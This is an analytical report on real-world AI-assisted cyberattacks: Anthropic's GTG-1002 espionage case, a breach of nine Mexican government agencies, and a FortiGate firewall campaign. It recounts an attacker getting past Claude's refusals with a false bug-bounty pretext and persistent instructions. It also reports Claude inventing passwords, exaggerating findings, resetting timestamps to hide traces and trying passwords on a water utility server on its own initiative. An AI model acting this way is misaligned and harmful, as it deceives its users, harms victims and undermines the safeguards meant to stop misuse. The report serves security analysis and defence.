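| Measure | Claude's share, break-in | Claude's share, database theft |
|---|---|---|
| Time, full range | 86–99% | 86–99% |
| Time, short reviews with short runs and long with long | 96–97% | 95–96% |
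| Actions listed | 88% | 82% |

Only counting actions gives a result between 80 and 90% in both examples. That result also fits Graham's written testimony, in which Claude automated 80 to 90% of the campaign's "tasks" and people reviewed its output and directed it in the rest. But the match may be a coincidence, because Anthropic meant the lists as illustrations and could have split them differently. For example, scanning a network and listing the services on it could count as one action or two.

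Anthropic did not publish what its percentage counts, and its staff described the figure in several ways. According to the full report, Claude carried out 80 to 90% of "tactical operations", and people contributed 10 to 20% of "total effort". According to Anthropic's website, AI performed 80 to 90% of "the campaign". In his spoken testimony, Graham called it the share of the work "that previously required humans". These are different quantities. Choosing a target, for example, is part of the campaign but not a tactical operation. A task that used to take a person a week and takes Claude an hour would count for far more in a measure of work people used to do than in a measure of hours spent on the campaign.

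None of these versions clearly includes the work of building the framework, and including it can change the result a lot. Anthropic gave no hours, so the figures here are invented. Suppose Claude spent eight hours on each of 30 targets and people spent half an hour on each. The human share of the time would be 6%. If a programmer had also spent 160 hours building the framework, the share would be 42%. With 300 targets it would fall to 11%, because the framework needs building only once. A group with such a framework therefore has good reason to attack as many targets as possible.

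Anthropic wrote that it based the percentage on the tempo of the operation, the volume of requests and patterns of activity, but it gave few numbers for these. Its website first claimed that Claude had made thousands of requests per second at the peak. On 14 November, a day after publication, Anthropic changed this to thousands of requests in all, "often multiple per second". The original wording had overstated the speed by a factor of hundreds or more. The corrected rate still shows that software, not a person at a keyboard, was sending the requests, but it doesn't show how much of the sequence the attackers had written into that software beforehand.

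Anthropic's other clue was that Claude took in far more data than it produced as text. The company took this to confirm that the model was analysing stolen material, not explaining things for a person to read. This is good evidence of what Claude was doing, but little evidence of who had decided it should do so.

The examples also suggest that human approval controlled less than the list of decision points implies. In the break-in, Claude tested its attack before anyone approved it. In the database theft, Claude created the hidden account and downloaded the data "to local system" before the human review. If that system belonged to the attackers, the data had left the victim before anyone approved taking it. In its ATT&CK entry on the campaign, MITRE assumed instead that Claude had only gathered the data in one place and that the approval came before the data left.

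The 80 to 90% figure is therefore best treated as Anthropic's estimate of the share of individual steps the AI carried out. It is believable as a share of steps, and the AI's share of the time may be even higher. The figure does not measure how much of the attack people had planned or decided.

Graham and Klein also estimated that Claude let the attackers do the work of about ten people with one human operator. Graham called this estimate preliminary, and neither explained how Anthropic had arrived at it.

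### Invented passwords and exaggerated finds

Anthropic wrote that Claude often overstated its findings and occasionally made up data. For example, it claimed to have passwords that did not work and presented public information as an important discovery. Klein told The Wall Street Journal that Claude sometimes reported getting into an internal system when it had not. Anthropic called such errors "an obstacle to fully autonomous cyberattacks" because the attackers had to check every result carefully.

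It is unclear how often Claude invented information. Anthropic wrote on its website that Claude "occasionally" invented passwords, while Graham told the House Committee on Homeland Security that the models "frequently" made things up, but neither gave a count.

The need for careful checking is also hard to reconcile with the times in the two examples. A person who spends two to ten minutes on the results of several hours' work can read a summary and perhaps try a password or two, but cannot check everything. Some errors would have surfaced anyway, since a false password fails as soon as Claude tries it, but only someone who knows the subject can recognise a false claim to have found valuable secrets. The attackers may have checked such claims later, outside the times Anthropic reported, or may not have checked them thoroughly.

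Anthropic was describing the models of 2025. By July 2026, when AI agents carried out an entire breach of Hugging Face, such errors no longer ruled out a fully autonomous attack.

### The dispute over the report

Security specialists began to criticise the November report within a day. In its May 2026 digest, Check Point Research said the report was disputed because it lacked indicators of compromise, but critics also questioned the attribution to China, the novelty of the attacks, the degree of autonomy and Anthropic's motives.

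Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, complained on LinkedIn that the report had no indicators and nothing that defenders could act on. The Stack quoted a consultant known as Kostas T, who summed up the report as "90% Flex 10% Value", and a specialist called djnn, who complained that little in it was verifiable. Murray (2025), in *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks*, compared the report with a recent warning from American and allied cyber agencies about Chinese espionage. That warning did include detailed indicators.

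Klein replied that Anthropic had shared indicators privately with technology firms, research labs and others that had signed information-sharing agreements. "It's just not something that we wanted to share with the general public," Klein told CyberScoop. Graham later told Congress that the recipients included other leading AI companies.

Private sharing helps the organisations that receive the indicators, but not a chemical manufacturer that has no agreement with Anthropic. But publishing the indicators would not have settled how much of the work Claude did, which was the main question in most of the coverage.

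Jen Easterly, a former director of CISA, the American cyber defence agency, asked for evidence on that question. In comments quoted by CyberScoop, she gave Anthropic credit for disclosing the attacks but wrote that outsiders still did not know which tasks AI had really sped up, where it had made things up or how often people had to step in. She wanted to see prompts, code samples and failures. Anthropic could have answered much of this from its own logs by publishing an anonymised table of requests, errors and approvals for a single victim.

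Anthropic had "high confidence" that a Chinese state-sponsored group was responsible. *Anthropic says Chinese hackers used its AI in online attack* (2025), a New York Times article reprinted in The Star, pointed out that Anthropic's report did not explain why. Klein later told CyberScoop that the group's infrastructure and behaviour overlapped with those of earlier Chinese state hackers, and that its targets fit the interests of China's Ministry of State Security. He also said that the group mostly worked from nine to six, took weekends off and seemed to stop for a Chinese holiday, and that there was more evidence he could not reveal. Graham told Congress much the same, adding that the group took lunch breaks.

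Working hours are weak evidence because they fit any office in the same time zone and attackers can fake them. The overlap in infrastructure would be much stronger evidence, but Anthropic did not publish it. The attribution may well be right, but for now it depends on trust in Anthropic's investigators.

The working hours could also help show how autonomous the campaign was. If Claude stopped in the evenings and at weekends, it was probably waiting for people to approve the next step, but if only the people stopped, the agents worked alone for long periods. Anthropic could tell which from its logs, but it published no hourly activity data.

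Two critics found it strange that Chinese state hackers would use an American model. Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, told CyberScoop that such a group would more likely build something in private, and suggested that Beijing wanted Washington to notice. A veteran researcher known as The Grugq asked why the hackers needed Anthropic if China was doing so well in AI. Graham said the group probably chose Claude because it was good at coding and at working as an agent. The group also hid its connections and spread its work over many accounts, which suggests that it did not want Anthropic to catch it.

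Beaumont told Ars Technica that the attackers "aren't inventing something new here" (*Researchers question Anthropic claim that AI-assisted attack was 90% autonomous*, 2025). The article compared AI to Metasploit, a hacking toolkit that has been in use for decades without greatly changing what attackers can do. It also asked how useful the automation was if so few attacks succeeded, and whether people working by hand would have done better.

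Anthropic's report also describes the tools as standard, and Graham told Congress that the campaign had produced no fundamentally new techniques. The disagreement was over what this meant. In Live Science's *Experts divided over claim that Chinese hackers launched world-first AI-powered cyber attack*, Mike Wilkes, who teaches at Columbia University and New York University, called the attacks themselves "trivial" but found the AI's role in coordinating them alarming. His argument is the stronger one, because a person using a toolkit like Metasploit still has to choose each tool and interpret its output, and in Anthropic's account Claude did both for hours at a time. The question about success rates remains open, because nobody knows how many of the same 30 targets a human team would have entered, or how long it would have taken.

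**Degree of autonomy.** Dan Tentler, founder of the security firm Phobos Group, refused to believe that attackers could get so much more out of these models than anyone else. He asked Ars Technica why the models would give attackers what they want 90% of the time while other users got flattery, refusals and nonsense. But the 90% figure was the share of the work Claude did, not how often it succeeded. An attack could fail even when Claude did nearly all the steps, and most did.

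Others accepted most of the facts but questioned the emphasis on AI autonomy. Katerina Mitrokotsa, a professor of cybersecurity at the University of St. Gallen, told Live Science that the campaign looked like "a hybrid model", with AI doing the mapping, scanning and collecting while people supervised the important decisions. She thought existing scripts could have achieved similar efficiency. Seun Ajao of Manchester Metropolitan University found many of the details convincing but thought the autonomy was probably overstated. James Corera of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute said that people still anchored "key elements", according to The Star.

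All three descriptions fit the six phases in Anthropic's report. They fit less well with its summary, which called the campaign the first documented attack "largely executed without human intervention at scale". Klein was more cautious in interviews, and told CyberScoop that Anthropic had not called the campaign fully automatic because it still needed a human operator.

Independent evidence also indicated that this much automation was possible. CyberScoop noted that researchers at New York University had built a similar framework earlier in 2025 with a publicly available version of ChatGPT and automated large parts of a ransomware attack. heise online's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack* mentioned Hexstrike, a package that lets AI agents run more than 150 security tools, but said such software still needed a lot of human expertise.

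**Motives.** Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, accused Anthropic of "scaring everyone with dubious studies" so that governments would regulate open-source models out of existence. When Senator Chris Murphy expressed alarm about the attack, LeCun told him he was being "played by people who want regulatory capture", meaning rules that favour established companies. According to heise online, Daniel Card, a security professional, called the report "a marketing stunt".

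Anthropic did stand to gain. It advised security teams to use AI for defence, and it sells AI. In December, Graham used the case to argue for limits on exports of advanced chips to China, reasoning that Anthropic could catch Chinese hackers because they had to use an American model. LeCun had interests of his own, since Meta had released many of its models openly. But the disclosure was also awkward for Anthropic, which was reporting that spies had used its own product to break into large organisations and that its safeguards had taken up to two weeks to notice.

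These interests could explain why Anthropic chose the most dramatic wording for its summary. They are not evidence that it invented the campaign, and most of the critics did not suggest it had.

### What China, Congress and MITRE made of it

A Bloomberg reporter asked about the case at the Chinese foreign ministry's briefing on 14 November. The spokesman, Lin Jian, said that he was not familiar with the specifics, that such accusations were groundless and that China opposes hacking, according to the ministry's *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Lin Jian’s Regular Press Conference on November 14, 2025* (2025). The Chinese embassy in Washington told The Wall Street Journal that tracing cyberattacks is complex, and accused the United States of using the subject to smear China. Neither response addressed any specifics in the report, which contained no technical evidence to dispute.

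Republicans on the House Committee on Homeland Security (2025) wrote to Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, on 26 November and asked him to testify. Their letter repeated Anthropic's main findings, including the 80 to 90% figure and the false passwords, and nearly all its footnotes cite Anthropic's report. It described AI as a "force multiplier", a phrase Check Point later used for the period before AI became an operator. The headline of the committee's press release, House Committee on Homeland Security's *Homeland Republicans Request Anthropic, Google, Quantum Xchange Testimony* (2025), called the operation "AI-Assisted, Partially Autonomous", which was milder than Anthropic's own language.

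Graham appeared in Amodei's place on 17 December. By then some members of Congress were claiming more than the evidence supported. Seth Magaziner, a Democrat from Rhode Island, said that China had launched the first known AI-powered cyberattack "against our country". Graham's written statement described the targets only as foreign governments and global companies. Some of those companies may have been American, but Anthropic had not identified them.

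MITRE added the campaign to ATT&CK in version 19, dated 28 April 2026 in MITRE's *Version History*. The entry, called "Anthropic AI-orchestrated Campaign", lists more than 20 known techniques used in it, from scanning networks to creating a hidden account. MITRE was more careful than Anthropic about who was responsible, writing of "a likely China nexus espionage actor" where Anthropic had written of a state-sponsored group. It also made people the subject of almost every sentence, writing that "the adversary used Claude Code to" scan, test or copy something, but it accepted that human involvement was minimal.

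The ATT&CK entry has only two references, both texts by Anthropic. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense, a research centre run by MITRE, reproduces them in its list of changes. Malpedia, a German catalogue of malicious software and the groups behind it, likewise files Anthropic's report under the name GTG-1002. The congressional letter, the ATT&CK entry and Check Point's summary are all based on Anthropic's reading of its own logs, so they do not independently confirm the case.

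Anthropic still treats the campaign as a landmark. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026), published in June 2026, sorted a year of the company's misuse cases by ATT&CK technique. GTG-1002 received the maximum risk score of 100, according to a summary by Aesop Academy (2026). The score reflected how an AI agent had linked standard techniques together by itself, rather than any unusual technique. This explanation is close to what Wilkes had said in November, and with it Anthropic concedes the critics' point about ordinary tools.

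In October 2026, MITRE also added the breach of the Mexican government agencies to the catalogue. The breach was Check Point's main evidence that AI had become an operator, but MITRE described it as "AI-assisted".

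## The breach of nine Mexican government agencies

According to the Israeli security start-up Gambit Security, an attacker used Claude Code and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 between late December 2025 and mid-February 2026 to break into nine Mexican government bodies and copy hundreds of millions of records. Gambit published a short account in late February and a technical report on 10 April. The company worked from the attacker's files, so it could count the instructions a person typed and the commands that followed. Anthropic never published those counts for GTG-1002.

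### How Gambit found the files

Gambit's researchers found evidence of the breach by chance while trying new ways of observing hackers online, according to Bloomberg's *Hacker Used Anthropic’s Claude to Steal Mexican Data Trove* (2026). They came across publicly available evidence of recent attacks, including a set of files containing long conversations with Claude about breaking into Mexican government systems. Check Point later wrote that the material came from servers the attacker controlled. Gambit also recovered more than 400 attack scripts and 20 exploits, each for a different known software flaw, according to *Claude Code & ChatGPT Used to Steal Millions of Records* (2026), the security firm SOCRadar's summary of the technical report.

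In February, Gambit said the activity had lasted roughly a month. By April it had traced the attacks over about seven weeks and found preparations from November 2025. The attacker had set up a project, written prompts in advance and approved certain patterns of commands, presumably so that Claude Code could run matching commands without asking each time. Gambit held back the full report to give the affected organisations more time to respond, as VPNCentral's *AI-assisted breach hit nine Mexican government agencies, report says* noted.

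Gambit published its February account together with the news that it had raised $61 million from investors. The blog post, Gambit Security's *Prevention has lost its edge. Resilience is the winning play* (2026), used the breach to argue that companies should worry less about keeping attackers out and more about recovering afterwards. Gambit therefore had a commercial reason to make the attack sound unstoppable.

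The April report is easier to test because it includes indicators of compromise. Unit 42, the research team of the security firm Palo Alto Networks, has since cited Gambit's report in its work on later intrusions in Latin America.

### What the attacker took

SOCRadar listed what the attacker took or reached at each organisation:

| Organisation | Data and systems |
|---|---|
| SAT, the federal tax authority | 195 million taxpayer records, 52 million directory records, passwords for the whole network, access to 305 servers |
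| Mexico City civil registry | About 220 million civil records, hundreds of court records, thousands of employees' logins |
| State of Mexico | 15.5 million vehicle records, 3.6 million property-owner records, millions of population registry entries |
| Jalisco state | 50,000 patient records, 17,000 records of domestic violence victims, 37 database servers, hidden software in 20 state agencies |
| INE, the national electoral institute | 13,800 voter card records |
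| Michoacán state | 2.28 million property records, 2,000 accounts with readable passwords |
| Monterrey water utility | 3,500 procurement records, 5,000 records of suppliers' bids |
| Tamaulipas state | Break-in to the system that manages user accounts |
| Mexico City health department | Break-in to an email server |

The tax authority and the civil registry lost far more records than the other seven combined. For two organisations, the list shows a break-in but no stolen records. The most sensitive sets of records are among the smallest. Exposing a list of 17,000 victims of domestic violence could harm the people on it more than exposing 15.5 million vehicle registrations would harm the vehicles' owners.

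Check Point Research put the total at roughly 400 million records. It gave no calculation, but the taxpayer and civil records come to 415 million, so it probably added those two and rounded down. Including vehicle and property records would bring the sum to about 436 million, and adding the tax authority's directory records would bring it to about 488 million. The February figures don't clarify the calculation, because Gambit's post lists "295 civil records", apparently missing the word "million". If Gambit meant 295 million, it had lowered its estimate of civil records by a quarter by April.

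Check Point also wrote that the breach exposed these records, but exposed records are not necessarily copied. At the electoral institute, for example, the attacker took 13,800 voter card records, while Gambit estimated that tens of millions were accessible.

The 195 million taxpayer records far outnumber Mexico's roughly 130 million inhabitants, so the number of records is not the number of people affected. *Hackers Allegedly Used AI Platforms to Breach Mexican Government* (Valverde, 2026) describes the records as data on individuals and entities, so they cover companies too. In February, Gambit put the stolen data at 150 gigabytes in total. That averages about 360 bytes for each of the 415 million records, enough for a name, an address and a few numbers but not for scanned documents.

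The number of victims also varies between reports. Gambit's February post lists nine institutions. Apostol (2026), in *Claude Code Weaponized in Mexican Government Cyberattack, Exposing Roughly 195 Million Identities*, reported at least ten government bodies and one financial institution. ThaiCERT's *Hackers Used Claude Code to Develop Attack Tools* (2026), published two days later, lists at least ten agencies, including the financial institution. The April report gives at least nine, none of them a bank. The total depends heavily on what counts as one victim, since Gambit counted Jalisco as one organisation although the attacker had planted hidden software in 20 of its agencies.

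Besides copying data, the attacker built a web service inside the tax authority that looked up taxpayers in its live systems, then a program that used the results to produce fake tax certificates. Miranda (2026) explained in *USMCA in the age of AI* that the attacker could not forge the official digital seal, but the certificates contained real data and would convince anyone who didn't check the seal.

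This suggests fraud as a motive, and Check Point called the attacker "financially motivated". Gambit was less definite, saying that the attacker wanted as many government identities as possible, perhaps to create false ones. Bloomberg reported that it was unclear what, if anything, the attacker had done with them. Gambit did not believe a foreign government was involved.

### How the attacker, Claude and GPT-4.1 divided the work

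Claude Code generated and ran about 75% of the commands that took effect on the victims' machines. At the tax authority, it scanned for weaknesses and wrote a script to exploit one of them. When the script failed, Claude edited it and tried again, making eight edits in seven minutes. Once inside another server, Claude found a weakness in the settings, suggested several ways to exploit it and helped the attacker take full control. It also reset a file's timestamps so that the change to the file would be harder to notice.

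GPT-4.1 analyzed data from the victims' systems but never accessed them directly. A program collected information from 305 of the tax authority's servers, such as their software, configuration and stored passwords and keys. It sent this to GPT-4.1, which turned it into 2,597 structured reports. Curtis Simpson, Gambit's chief strategy officer, told Bloomberg that the reports showed "the human operator" which internal targets to attack next and which passwords to use.

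Accounts differ on how the reports became new tasks. Check Point wrote in a blog post on the case that the two AI systems handled the work "automatically, in a loop". SOCRadar described the attacker as passing findings from one system to the other, which agrees with Simpson's description of reports addressed to a person. SOCRadar's account is more convincing, because a loop that ran by itself would not have needed more than a thousand typed instructions.

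Those instructions came from the attacker, who decided to go after the tax authority and wanted identity records above all. It is hard to say who chose the other targets. According to Simpson, the attacker asked Claude where else they could find such identities and which other systems to look in. Simpson concluded that some of the break-ins may have been opportunistic. Claude suggested at least some of the targets, so an investigator counting decisions would have to choose whether to attribute those to Claude or to the attacker, who accepted them.

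The attacker also relied on AI for knowledge. Miranda judged that the attacker had intermediate security skills and advanced experience with AI tools. They asked Claude to explain systems they didn't recognise, and their request for the taxpayer look-up service began "Make a Python or something like that". Someone with so little interest in the programming language would have struggled to build the service alone. But the preparations in November show that they knew how to set up an AI agent for a long project.

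Gambit's technical report called the breach "a hybrid, human-directed operation", as Miranda quoted it. Check Point's blog post called AI the "operational core" of the same attack. The two descriptions are compatible, since a person can direct an attack that AI carries out, but only Gambit's phrase mentions the human direction.

It is less certain that there was only one such person. In February, Gambit attributed the breach to "a small group of individuals". Its April report describes a single operator, and Check Point repeated this, but Live Science still wrote of a small group after the April report appeared. Files from a server can show that all the instructions came through one account, but several people can share an account. One person could have sent the 1,088 instructions over seven weeks, which is only about 22 a day, but two or three people could also have taken turns. The claim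 that AI let one attacker do a team's work depends on there having been only one attacker.

### Five commands per instruction

Gambit counted 1,088 prompts, or typed instructions, that led to 5,317 commands run by AI in 34 sessions. These totals give three averages:

| Average | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Commands per prompt | 5,317 ÷ 1,088 | 4.9 |
| Prompts per session | 1,088 ÷ 34 | 32 |
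| Commands per session | 5,317 ÷ 34 | 156 |

On these averages, the attacker supervised Claude closely, returning often enough to change direction, correct a mistake or stop. If each prompt counts as one human action and each command as one AI action, the human share of actions is 17%.

But an average can hide long stretches in which nobody intervened. If Claude had run 100 commands in response to each of 20 prompts, and an average of about three for each of the other 1,068, the overall average would still be 4.9. Some prompts may also have been questions that led to no commands. If half of them were, the other half averaged nearly ten.

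The totals also count every prompt equally, whether it is the word "Continue" or a page of detailed orders. The attacker's standing instructions and pre-approved commands guided Claude in every session without adding to the prompt count, so the attacker may have had more control than the ratio implies.

On the other hand, the ratio understates the AI's part because it leaves out GPT-4.1's 2,597 reports. A program requested them, so nobody had to type a prompt for each one. Adding them to the commands would give about seven pieces of AI work per prompt.

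A quarter of the remote commands did not come from Claude Code. Expert Insights' *Solo Hacker Used Claude and ChatGPT* (2026) reported that the attacker combined manual techniques with AI automation, so the attacker probably typed some of these commands by hand, and others may have come from ordinary scripts. If the 5,317 commands are the 75% that Claude Code generated, the remaining quarter is about 1,770 commands. This figure is uncertain because some of the 5,317 may have run on the attacker's own machine rather than a victim's.

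None of this shows how much of the time the human was involved. The attacker may have watched all of every session or left between prompts. Gambit has the individual prompts, so it could report more than averages. The longest run of commands between two prompts would show how far the attacker let Claude go alone, and the median run would show what was typical.

### Claude's refusals and the AI companies' response

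Claude did not cooperate at first. The attacker said they were looking for flaws for a bug bounty, in which organisations pay outsiders to report weaknesses, but also told Claude to delete logs and hide the command history. Claude called these instructions red flags and replied, "In legitimate bug bounty, you don't need to hide your actions". It also challenged the attacker to show that the work was legitimate.

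The attacker then stopped arguing and overcame the refusals with written instructions that carried over into later sessions. This took about 40 minutes, according to Gambit's February post. In SOCRadar's summary of the April report, the 40 minutes also include the break-in, running from the first refusal until the attacker's code was working on a government server.

Claude still refused some requests later in the campaign, according to Anthropic. *Mexican Government Multi-Agency AI-Assisted Breach (Gambit Security, Feb 2026)*, an entry in a personal wiki, adds that Claude declined to make certain tools. These refusals may have slowed the attacker, but they did not stop the campaign. At the start, Claude had objected to hiding traces, but it later reset the timestamps on a government server.

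An Anthropic representative told Bloomberg that the company had investigated Gambit's claims, disrupted the activity and banned the accounts. The representative said that Anthropic uses such cases to teach Claude to recognise misuse, and that a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6, has probes that can interrupt it. The statement includes no mention of an alert from Anthropic's own monitoring, which had caught GTG-1002 within two weeks. The company seems to have learned of this attack from Gambit.

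OpenAI also banned the attacker's accounts and thanked Gambit. But it said its tools had refused to comply with the attacker's attempts to break its rules, which is difficult to reconcile with the 2,597 reports on hacked servers. Both could be true if ChatGPT refused openly malicious questions while GPT-4.1 processed the server data. A request to summarise a server's settings and point out weak spots looks much like routine system administration, especially when it comes from a program rather than someone describing a crime. OpenAI could check its logs to see whether this happened.

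The bans are still useful evidence because two companies, each with its own records, accepted that this attacker had used, or tried to use, their models for hacking. Neither company confirmed how many commands Claude had run or what data the attacker had taken.

### Ordinary weaknesses

Gambit's technical report, as quoted in the wiki entry, attributes the breach to familiar weaknesses: poor patching, careless handling of passwords, too few barriers within networks and too little monitoring of individual machines. Standard security measures address all four. SOCRadar adds that some systems were so old that their makers no longer supported them. The 20 exploits were for flaws already listed in public catalogues, so the attacker did not need AI to discover new ones.

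AI made these weaknesses easier to exploit. An attacker working alone might once have given up on an unfamiliar server because learning how it worked would take a day. Here Claude could explain the system, write the code and correct it within minutes, which made it worth trying old flaws that nobody had previously had the patience to exploit.

This finding partly conflicts with Gambit's statement in February that "no amount of prevention investment" would have made the attack impossible. That is literally true of any attack, since no defence is perfect, but it suggests that better defences would have made little difference. The April findings suggest otherwise, as does the experience of Monterrey's water utility, where the attacker tried several methods of spreading through the network and made little progress. SOCRadar attributed this to better patching and maintenance, stricter control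 of passwords and a setting that makes it harder to impersonate a machine on the network.

### The Monterrey water utility

The utility serves the Monterrey metropolitan area in northern Mexico. SecurityWeek reported that Gambit asked Dragos, an industrial security firm, to assess the threat to the utility's control systems. These systems run equipment like pumps and valves, so an intruder who reached them might be able to interrupt the water supply. Dragos examined more than 350 files, most of them malicious scripts written by AI, and published its findings in *AI in the Breach*.

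The attacker got into the utility's office network in January 2026 and told Claude to explore it. Nothing in the files suggested that the attacker had planned to go after industrial equipment or knew much about it. Claude found a server running vNode, software that passes data between industrial equipment and office computers. Claude recognised what the software was for and rated the server as a valuable target because it might give access to the systems that controlled the water supply.

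Claude then found that a single password protected the server's web page. It read the manufacturer's documentation and drew up lists of likely passwords, including factory defaults and passwords based on the utility. An automated attempt to log in with these passwords failed. Dragos found no further sign that the attacker had reached the industrial systems.

This is the clearest example in the Mexican case of AI setting its own goal. The attacker had asked for a map of the network, and Claude picked out a kind of target the attacker had not mentioned. That went only slightly beyond the order, since anyone exploring a network for an intruder would be expected to report valuable targets. Trying the passwords was a bigger step. Dragos described it as Claude's action but did not say whether the attacker had approved it. If the attacker had, a person made the decision to go after a target Claude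 proposed. Otherwise, Claude began an attack on what might have been a city's water controls because it had found them in a search.

Dragos also found that Claude wrote the main program for use inside the network, which had 17,000 lines of code in 49 parts, and named it "BACKUPOSINT v9.0 APEX PREDATOR". This may be the same program that sent server data to GPT-4.1, since the two were about the same length, though Dragos described their functions differently. Whenever something failed during the intrusion, Claude repaired the program or added to it. Another tool, for controlling hacked machines remotely, went from a basic version to a professional one in two days.

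Dragos found only publicly available techniques and no new ability to attack industrial equipment. It wrote that it had not observed fully autonomous attacks on such systems in its investigations. In Dragos's view, AI matters here because it draws attention to industrial systems that an ordinary office-network intruder would not have recognised. Many utilities have had some protection because intruders knew little about these systems, but a capable model can now supply that knowledge.

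Dragos described a significant compromise of the utility's office network, while SOCRadar, summarising Gambit, stressed that the network had resisted. The attacker got in and took about 8,500 records on purchasing and bids, a small haul compared with those from the tax authority or the civil registry. Dragos's account is a second expert reading of the same evidence, since Gambit had recovered the files.

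### What the Mexican authorities said

Several of the organisations denied that anyone had broken in. The tax authority had not commented when Claims Journal (2026) carried the first version of Bloomberg's story on 25 February, but in the updated version it said it had reviewed its access logs and found no evidence of a breach. The electoral institute said it had not identified any unauthorised access in recent months.

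The state government of Jalisco also denied a breach and said that only federal networks had been affected. That contradicts the tax authority and the electoral institute, the two federal victims on Gambit's list. Monterrey's water utility said it had detected no intrusions in the second half of 2025. This may well be correct, because Dragos dated the break-in there to January 2026.

The other listed organisations that Bloomberg approached did not respond, and Mexico's digital agency declined to discuss the breaches. According to Valverde, the Ministry of Anticorruption and Good Government had opened investigations by early March to find out whether outsiders had broken in or insiders had misused their passwords.

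Mexico had several incidents at about the same time, so it is not always clear which one an official statement refers to. In December, officials said they were investigating breaches at various public institutions, but Bloomberg could not establish whether these included the attacks Gambit described. On 30 December, the tax authority denied a breach of its mobile app after someone offered 120,000 digital receipts for sale, as Mexico Business News' *SAT Denies Claims of Data Breach* (2025) reported. That denial came too early to be a response to Gambit. In another leak, the digital agency did admit a breach, acknowledging that intruders had used valid usernames and passwords, according to a document published by TV Azteca.

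The denials do not outweigh the recovered files. A clean access log is weak evidence that no breach occurred, because the attacker wanted logs deleted from the start and an intruder using a stolen password can look like an employee. Gambit had the conversations with Claude, the scripts and the results of the commands. Faking all this would have taken a great deal of work, and it would not explain why Anthropic and OpenAI banned the accounts.

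The attacker therefore very probably broke into at least some of the nine organisations. The amount of data taken is less certain, because the estimate depends on Gambit's reading of the attacker's files. The tax authority could check by comparing a sample of the recovered records with its own database and searching its network for the indicators that Gambit published.

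## Three smaller cases that Check Point cites

Besides GTG-1002's campaign and the Mexican breach, Check Point cited three other examples of AI in live attacks. In the first, a criminal logged in to hundreds of firewalls and used AI to plan what to do next. In the second, an attacker copied a database in a short burst of activity that an AI agent probably controlled. In the third, a criminal who stole passwords from more than 900 companies used AI mainly to look after the scanning software.

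### The FortiGate campaign

Fortinet's FortiGate devices are firewalls, which filter traffic between an organisation's network and the internet. Many also serve as VPN gateways. *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale*, published by Amazon's cloud computing company, AWS, describes how an attacker got into more than 600 of these devices in over 55 countries between 11 January and 18 February 2026. The number of organisations affected was probably lower, because some seem to have had several devices.

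Amazon's investigators judged that the attacker spoke Russian, probably wanted money and had low to medium technical skill. They knew of no link to a state. Bloomberg's *Hackers Used AI to Breach 600 Firewalls in Weeks, Amazon Says* (2026) described the attacker as a small group or possibly a single person.

The attacker scanned the internet for FortiGate devices whose administrator login page anyone could reach, then tried commonly reused passwords. Amazon saw no sign that the attacker had used a flaw in the FortiGate software. From each device they got into, the attacker took the configuration file, which held recoverable VPN passwords and a description of the internal network. With those passwords, the attacker could log in to the network as an employee would.

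AI helped both before and after the break-ins. It wrote scripts for scanning, reading the stolen files and mapping the networks behind the firewalls. Amazon recognised the code as AI-written because its comments merely repeated function names and more effort had gone into formatting than functionality. AI also drew up attack plans with step-by-step instructions, time estimates and expected success rates. In one case, the attacker gave a model the complete layout of a victim's network, including working passwords, and asked how to get into systems the attacker had not yet been able to access.

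Amazon found that the attacker used models from at least two companies but did not name them, as The Hacker News (2026) noted. Cyber and Ramen, the security blog that Check Point linked to instead of Amazon's account, identified the models as DeepSeek and Claude. Its researcher had found an exposed server with more than 1,400 files, apparently from the same campaign. According to CyberInsider's summary of the findings, *Hacker used AI to breach 600 FortiGate appliances across 55 countries*, a program called CHECKER2 connected to many VPNs at once and scanned the networks behind them. A second program, ARXON, passed the results to the two models, which assessed weak points and planned the next steps.

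CHECKER2's logs list 2,516 targets in 106 countries, about four times the number of devices Amazon counted. *AI Autopsy* (Williams, 2026) calls them potential targets, so the figure is not a count of break-ins. But according to CyberInsider, each run started from a FortiGate configuration file, and the program worked through thousands of stolen files. If so, the attacker had files from many more devices than Amazon counted, perhaps including some that other criminals had stolen.

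It is less clear who carried out the work inside the networks. Amazon reports that the models produced accurate sequences of commands, but the attacker struggled whenever conditions differed from the plan, and could not repair a failed exploit or think of another approach. This suggests that a person was usually following written instructions, because an agent that saw the error messages could have adjusted, as Claude did at the Mexican tax authority.

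The exposed server also contained evidence of a larger role for AI. A settings file allowed Claude to run several hacking tools without asking, with passwords for a network already filled in. Williams also reported that the attacker was using HexStrike, the package that lets AI agents run security tools, in December 2025 and replaced it with ARXON within eight weeks. The attacker seems to have wanted AI to run tools directly. But the settings file doesn't prove that Claude ran them, and none of these accounts gives the number of commands it ran. The server held folders of Claude's prompts and task results, which might contain the answer.

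Nick Harris, security chief at the company that published Williams's article, did not consider this an AI-generated attack. He called it "standard automation via custom tooling" and worried more that AI had lowered the skill needed. His description fits the scanning, which ordinary programs carried out after AI had helped write them. It fits ARXON less well, because a conventional scanner does not read the results from an unfamiliar network and write a new plan for it.

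The attacker took complete databases of passwords from several organisations and targeted backup servers. Criminals often disable backups before a ransomware attack so that victims cannot restore their files without paying, but Amazon did not report that any ransomware followed. The attacker mostly failed against better-defended networks and moved on. In notes on one victim, the attacker described its most important systems as "well-protected".

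Amazon found the attacker's server during routine threat tracking. The attacker had left plans, passwords and victims' data there, unencrypted and open to anyone, so Amazon could see in detail how the campaign worked. Amazon published two internet addresses as indicators of compromise. Team Cymru, a firm that analyses internet traffic, looked up one of them and reported the results in *Tracking CyberStrikeAI Usage*. It found that the address was running CyberStrikeAI, an open-source platform for AI-assisted security testing, and had exchanged traffic with FortiGate devices.

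A March article in The Hacker News (2026) went further and reported that the attacker had carried out the attacks with CyberStrikeAI. That is plausible, but another program on the same server could have produced the traffic. The article also quoted a researcher who believed that the tool's developer, who is based in China, had some ties to the Chinese government. Since anyone can download the tool, any such ties are weak evidence about the Russian-speaking attacker. Even so, an outside company had added to Amazon's findings within weeks, which nobody could do for GTG-1002 because no indicators were public.

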